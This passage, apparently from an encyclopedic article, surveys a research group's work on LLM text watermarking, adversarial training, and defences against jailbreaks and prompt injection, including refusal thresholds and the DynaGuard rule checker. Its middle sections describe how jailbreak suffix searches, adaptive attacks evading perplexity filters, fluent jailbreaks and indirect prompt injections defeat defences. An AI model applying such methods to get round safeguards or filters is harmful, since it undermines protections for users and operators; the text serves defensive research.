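Another objection came in July 2023, when Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* pointed out that the green list systematically biases what a model writes, in some cases noticeably. On average, the watermark moderately raises the chance of less likely words. For example, if the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, with half the vocabulary green and δ at 2, the first word's chance falls to 83% when averaged over all the ways of colouring the two words.

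Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, proposed an alternative in 2022 that leaves the probabilities alone and changes only where the randomness comes from. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine the "random" number that picks the next token. Averaged over possible keys, each token keeps its original probability, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it.

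Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to this family. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, gives them keyed random scores, and compares them in pairs over many rounds, keeping the higher scorer each time. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high scores. Google tested it on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

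Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool shouldn't give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. The objection is stronger against the green list, which shifts the probabilities by design. With keyed sampling, the key and the preceding words may determine the next word, so the model may give less varied answers to the same request.

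OpenAI's textGrain is designed to limit that drawback. Xiang Li, first author of its technical paper, gave Fan the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50% and the word choice is still partly random under any one key. In this simple case, a green list with δ of about 0.85 could produce the same split. But textGrain is also meant to preserve the average when the words aren't equally likely, and it sets an explicit limit on how much randomness the watermark may use up.

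### Use by other researchers

Researchers have kept using the green list even as companies have chosen other methods. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) combines it with other signals and includes it in every comparison. *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) trains a network to decide which tokens to favour, but still describes the output as green and red tokens. In one example, the unmarked text has 69 red tokens and 53 green, and the marked text has 42 red and 83 green. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) calculates how often green tokens should appear at a given setting, so that developers can choose a watermark's strength without trial and error.

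The method can also be used to detect training on a dataset. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) does this by watermarking rephrased versions of the dataset, and Kirchenbauer's dissertation proposes a similar approach.

Open code helped the watermark spread. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released their code with the paper, and Hugging Face later built the watermark and its detector into Transformers, its widely used library for running language models. SynthID-Text joined the same library in October 2024, so developers can now switch on either one. This makes both easy to test, but it is little evidence of how many people use them.

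### Incentives and the law

A company gains little by being the only one to watermark its text, because users who want to hide their use of AI can go elsewhere. Goldstein discussed the political and economic incentives around adoption in March 2023, in TWIML AI's *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein*. In the reliability study that June, he and his co-authors wrote that the drawback of watermarks and other methods that act during text generation is that the model's owner has to adopt them.

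By August 2024, OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but the company's staff disagreed about releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text. *Position* (2025) argued that watermarking would spread only where it served the people involved. It suggested letting a trusted party, such as one that needs to detect misuse, supply watermarking instructions for the model to follow.

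Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Ball (2026) explained in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it generally calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is enough. Very short texts are exempt. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the threshold is 200 tokens and that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than that, as reported by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

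The large providers have taken different routes:

- Google already used SynthID on most of its generated text before the deadline, according to ACS Information Age.
- Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text on new Claude models worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It is still adding it to older models.
- OpenAI is making textGrain the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while business customers elsewhere can opt in, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.
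- Mistral described a keyed-sampling watermark in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December, with detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

None of the four uses the green list as the Maryland group published it.

Access to detectors is less settled. According to the law firm Bristows, the Code requires detection tools to be available to users at all times and normally free. OpenAI has endorsed the Code, but at launch it limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector identified about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. With a 1% false positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 100.

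According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the law generally requires a visible label on AI text only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

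## Attacks on language models and the defences the group tested

The group's work on defending models against altered inputs began with images. By 2019, researchers had broken most published defences against adversarial examples, and adversarial training was one of the few that still worked. The developer alters training images to fool the network, then trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Its drawback was the extra computation. A strong attack takes several steps, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training against a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

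### Adversarial training at almost no extra cost

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed most of that cost by making one calculation do two jobs. Training software computes the gradient for the parameters by working backwards through the network from its output. The same backward pass can also give a gradient for the pixels, for almost no extra work. The free method uses the first gradient to update the parameters as usual, and the second, g, to change the perturbation δ (the pattern added to the image) so that the error rises:

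δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the sign of g determines whether a pixel gets brighter or darker, and clipping keeps the total change within the limit.

A single update gives a weak attack. The method therefore trains on the same batch of images m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time, and makes only 1/m as many passes through the whole dataset. The total number of training steps stays the same. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 and a 20-step attack:

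| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 780 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |
| Standard adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |

On ImageNet, the free method took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four graphics processors, whereas an earlier team had used 128 processors to train against a different kind of attack. The network classified 43% of attacked images correctly, but the attacker could change pixels by only 2 out of 255, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76% to 64%. With a limit of 4 out of 255, the free method reached 32% on attacked images, while standard training against a two-step attack reached 36% but took about three and a half times as long.

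*Fast is better than free* (2020) soon argued for a quicker alternative to the free method, but researchers still use it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with the free method, and *SORA* (2026) compares it with a newer way of speeding up adversarial training.

### Do the lessons carry over to text?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Andy Zou and other researchers showed that software could find jailbreaks by searching for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, stops the model from refusing. The strings usually looked like gibberish. Some that worked on open models also worked on ChatGPT.

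In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) examined whether the familiar image defences would work for language models. They tested one or two simple examples of each main type (detecting attacks, altering the input, and adversarial training) against Zou's attack on small open models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. The attack used 20-token strings and up to 513,000 model evaluations.

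The detector was a perplexity filter. It averages how surprising each token is, given the tokens before it, and blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold T:

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) > T

A second version applies the test to each stretch of ten tokens, so that it can detect a short burst of gibberish within a long fluent request. Both versions caught essentially every attack string, but they also flagged ordinary prompts, on average about 6% for the simple filter and 9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues rounded this to one in ten and called it untenable if the system simply discarded those prompts. They suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

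The group then tried an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a known defence. When the search also had to keep perplexity low, its strings nearly always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Lowering perplexity further made the strings useless as jailbreaks. Shorter strings did somewhat better, and 32% of 10-token strings passed the windowed filter.

For the second type of defence, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the model. They also tried splitting the text into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". This keeps the wording the same but can break up an attack string that depends on particular tokens. The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmful requests.

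| Input | Vicuna | Guanaco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request alone | 5% | 31% |
| Request with attack string | 79% | 96% |
| With attack string, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
| With attack string, re-split | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing stopped the attack almost completely on these two models. On a third, Alpaca, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time, mainly because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also reduced scores on ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15%. Re-splitting lowered Vicuna's score from 54 to 48 and made it slightly more likely to comply with plain harmful requests, perhaps because it had learned to refuse only text split in the usual way. Using an open model as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to that model could still make it reproduce an attack string.

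Adversarial training did worst, but the test only loosely followed the method used for image models. Finding one attack string could take hours on several processors, so the researchers couldn't make new ones at every training step. Instead, they added harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals, to the training data. Further training on this mix reduced Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but the attack still worked 95% of the time. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same token over and over.

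### Why simple filters looked promising

Tokens can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so a text attacker has to try many substitutions. Jain and colleagues estimated that this took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an image attack. Text attackers also had difficulty satisfying two goals at once, such as defeating the model and sounding fluent. Image attackers had usually overcome filters by adding this kind of second goal.

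The researchers concluded that defences for language models needed a different threat model. Changes to a prompt don't have to go unnoticed, so it makes little sense to limit the attacker to small ones, and the researchers proposed limiting computation instead. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the attacker can't see inside the filter, because someone who has all of a model's parameters can usually retrain it to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. They were cautious about how long the defenders' advantage would last, since a better search method could make text as hard to defend as images.

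This argument applies only to attackers who rely on such searches, and people were already writing jailbreaks by hand, in fluent sentences. Jain and colleagues had set their threshold high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their dataset, so the filter could catch strange text but not harmful requests in normal English.

### What later attackers found

Two teams tested the filter and paraphrasing again in 2025, this time against prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to two agents and eight defences, including the filter and paraphrasing. Every defence failed more than half the time. One agent had obeyed only 9% of the original injected instructions without any defence, but that low rate was a poor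 guide to how it would cope with a determined attacker. Zhan and colleagues got past paraphrasing by building on the attack that Jain's team had tried in 2023.

Tests on Google's Gemini 2.0 showed a more serious weakness in the filter, because attacks succeeded without being adapted to evade it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the perplexity threshold to flag 1% of harmless material, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their three main attack methods write natural sentences, which don't have unusual perplexity. Paraphrasing as a defence helped only a little.

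In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found the same weakness with ordinary jailbreaks. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources and tested defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Another research team's version of the perplexity filter caught nothing in 3,000 test records. These attackers weren't adaptive either.

The problem extends beyond simple defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They also found gradient-based searches for text unreliable and recommended other methods. This supports the 2023 observation about weak search methods but not the hope that came with it, because attackers can instead use reinforcement learning, have a language model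 revise their prompts, or ask people to write them.

Adversarial training has since worked better than the 2023 experiments suggested. Shi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on them. The model became harder to attack without getting noticeably worse at other tasks. They still recommend adding protections outside the model, because no training set can cover every attack.

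### Prompt search as an attack and as a measuring tool

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ before Zou's attack appeared. PEZ could get past the safeguards of the image generator Midjourney, but it wasn't strong enough to jailbreak chatbots. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that automatically found inputs can cause many kinds of unwanted behaviour besides harmful answers, including the disclosure of hidden instructions. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial agents' memory, web access and other added components create weaknesses that people can exploit without knowing any machine learning.

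Prompt search also has a constructive use in measuring what a model has memorised. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the search method from Zou's attack for this in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. The work came from Carnegie Mellon, and Goldstein isn't an author.

A model can be made to produce almost any text if the prompt is long enough, for instance by including the text and asking for a copy. So the test looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly, and calculates

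compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

If the shortest prompt that makes a model output a 40-token passage has 8 tokens, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5. A prompt that short can't contain all the information in the passage, so much of the passage was presumably stored in the model. If the shortest prompt has 50 tokens, the ratio is 0.8. The researchers count a text from the training data as memorised when the ratio is above 1, though they leave open whether a court or regulator should choose a different threshold.

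The search starts with five random tokens. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it adds five. By this test, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. Random strings never had a ratio above 1, nor did sentences from news articles published after the model's training. Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotations.

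The most useful results concern unlearning, where developers try to remove material from a trained model. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it continues correctly. In one experiment, a model could not complete any of the test items after 16 steps of unlearning, but short prompts could still recover a considerable share of them. Another team had reported making Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, yet Schwarzschild and colleagues found nearly as much memorised text afterwards as before. Developers could therefore pass the usual test while the model still contained the material.

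The measure can understate memorisation, because the search may miss the shortest prompt and so report too low a ratio. It can also overstate memorisation. A short request to count from 1 to 1,000, for example, gives a very high ratio for text that the model can work out without having memorised it. Each text also needs its own search, so testing a whole training set would take far more computing power than the researchers had.

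### Adjustable refusals and custom rules

Some of the group's later safety work gives developers more control over what a model refuses. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds a special token to the start of every training response, marking it as either a refusal or an answer. Before replying, the model assigns a probability to the refusal token, and the developer sets the threshold above which it refuses. If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses with a threshold of 0.2 and answers with a threshold of 0.5. Without this method, changing how often a model refuses usually means retraining it.

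The researchers tested the idea with Llama 3 8B on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. They measured F1, which is high only when a model refuses most of the requests it should and few of the others. Adding the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 even before they adjusted the threshold, and wrongful refusals fell from 18% to 13%.

Separate tokens for different reasons to refuse allow finer control. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two kinds of request raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and barely changed wrongful refusals. Doing the same with a single token for all refusals pushed wrongful refusals to 23%. Even after the token for an answer, the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases, as judged by a language model. The method isn't a defence against jailbreaks, because Jain and colleagues assume that users aren't malicious and can't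 insert the tokens themselves.

DynaGuard is a separate model that checks a chatbot's replies against rules written by the business that runs the chatbot. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund its chatbot offered by mistake. A standard safety filter would have missed this mistake because it checks for things like violence and hate speech.

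The Maryland researchers and their partners at the bank Capital One created about 40,000 sets of rules with sample conversations, and trained DynaGuard on a mix of these and ordinary safety data. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses rules that don't appear in the training data. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | DynaBench | Average of six safety tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
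| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DynaGuard training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

DynaGuard's advantage is in following new rules. On the ordinary safety tests, GuardReasoner was slightly ahead. The DynaBench comparison also favours DynaGuard to some extent, because DynaGuard's training data came from the same project and had a similar format, while the other guard models had trained for narrower tasks. IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, gives better evidence that DynaGuard can handle unfamiliar rules. When DynaGuard explained each violation and the small model Ministral-8B tried again, Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other guard models didn't improve it.

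These scores come from fixed test sets, the kind of evidence that Nasr and colleagues criticised a month later. Reliance on fixed tests matters more when the guard has to stop a user who is trying to get around it than when it has to catch a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Other researchers have also worked on custom rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) cites DynaGuard as earlier work and trains guard models to identify every rule that an agent has broken.
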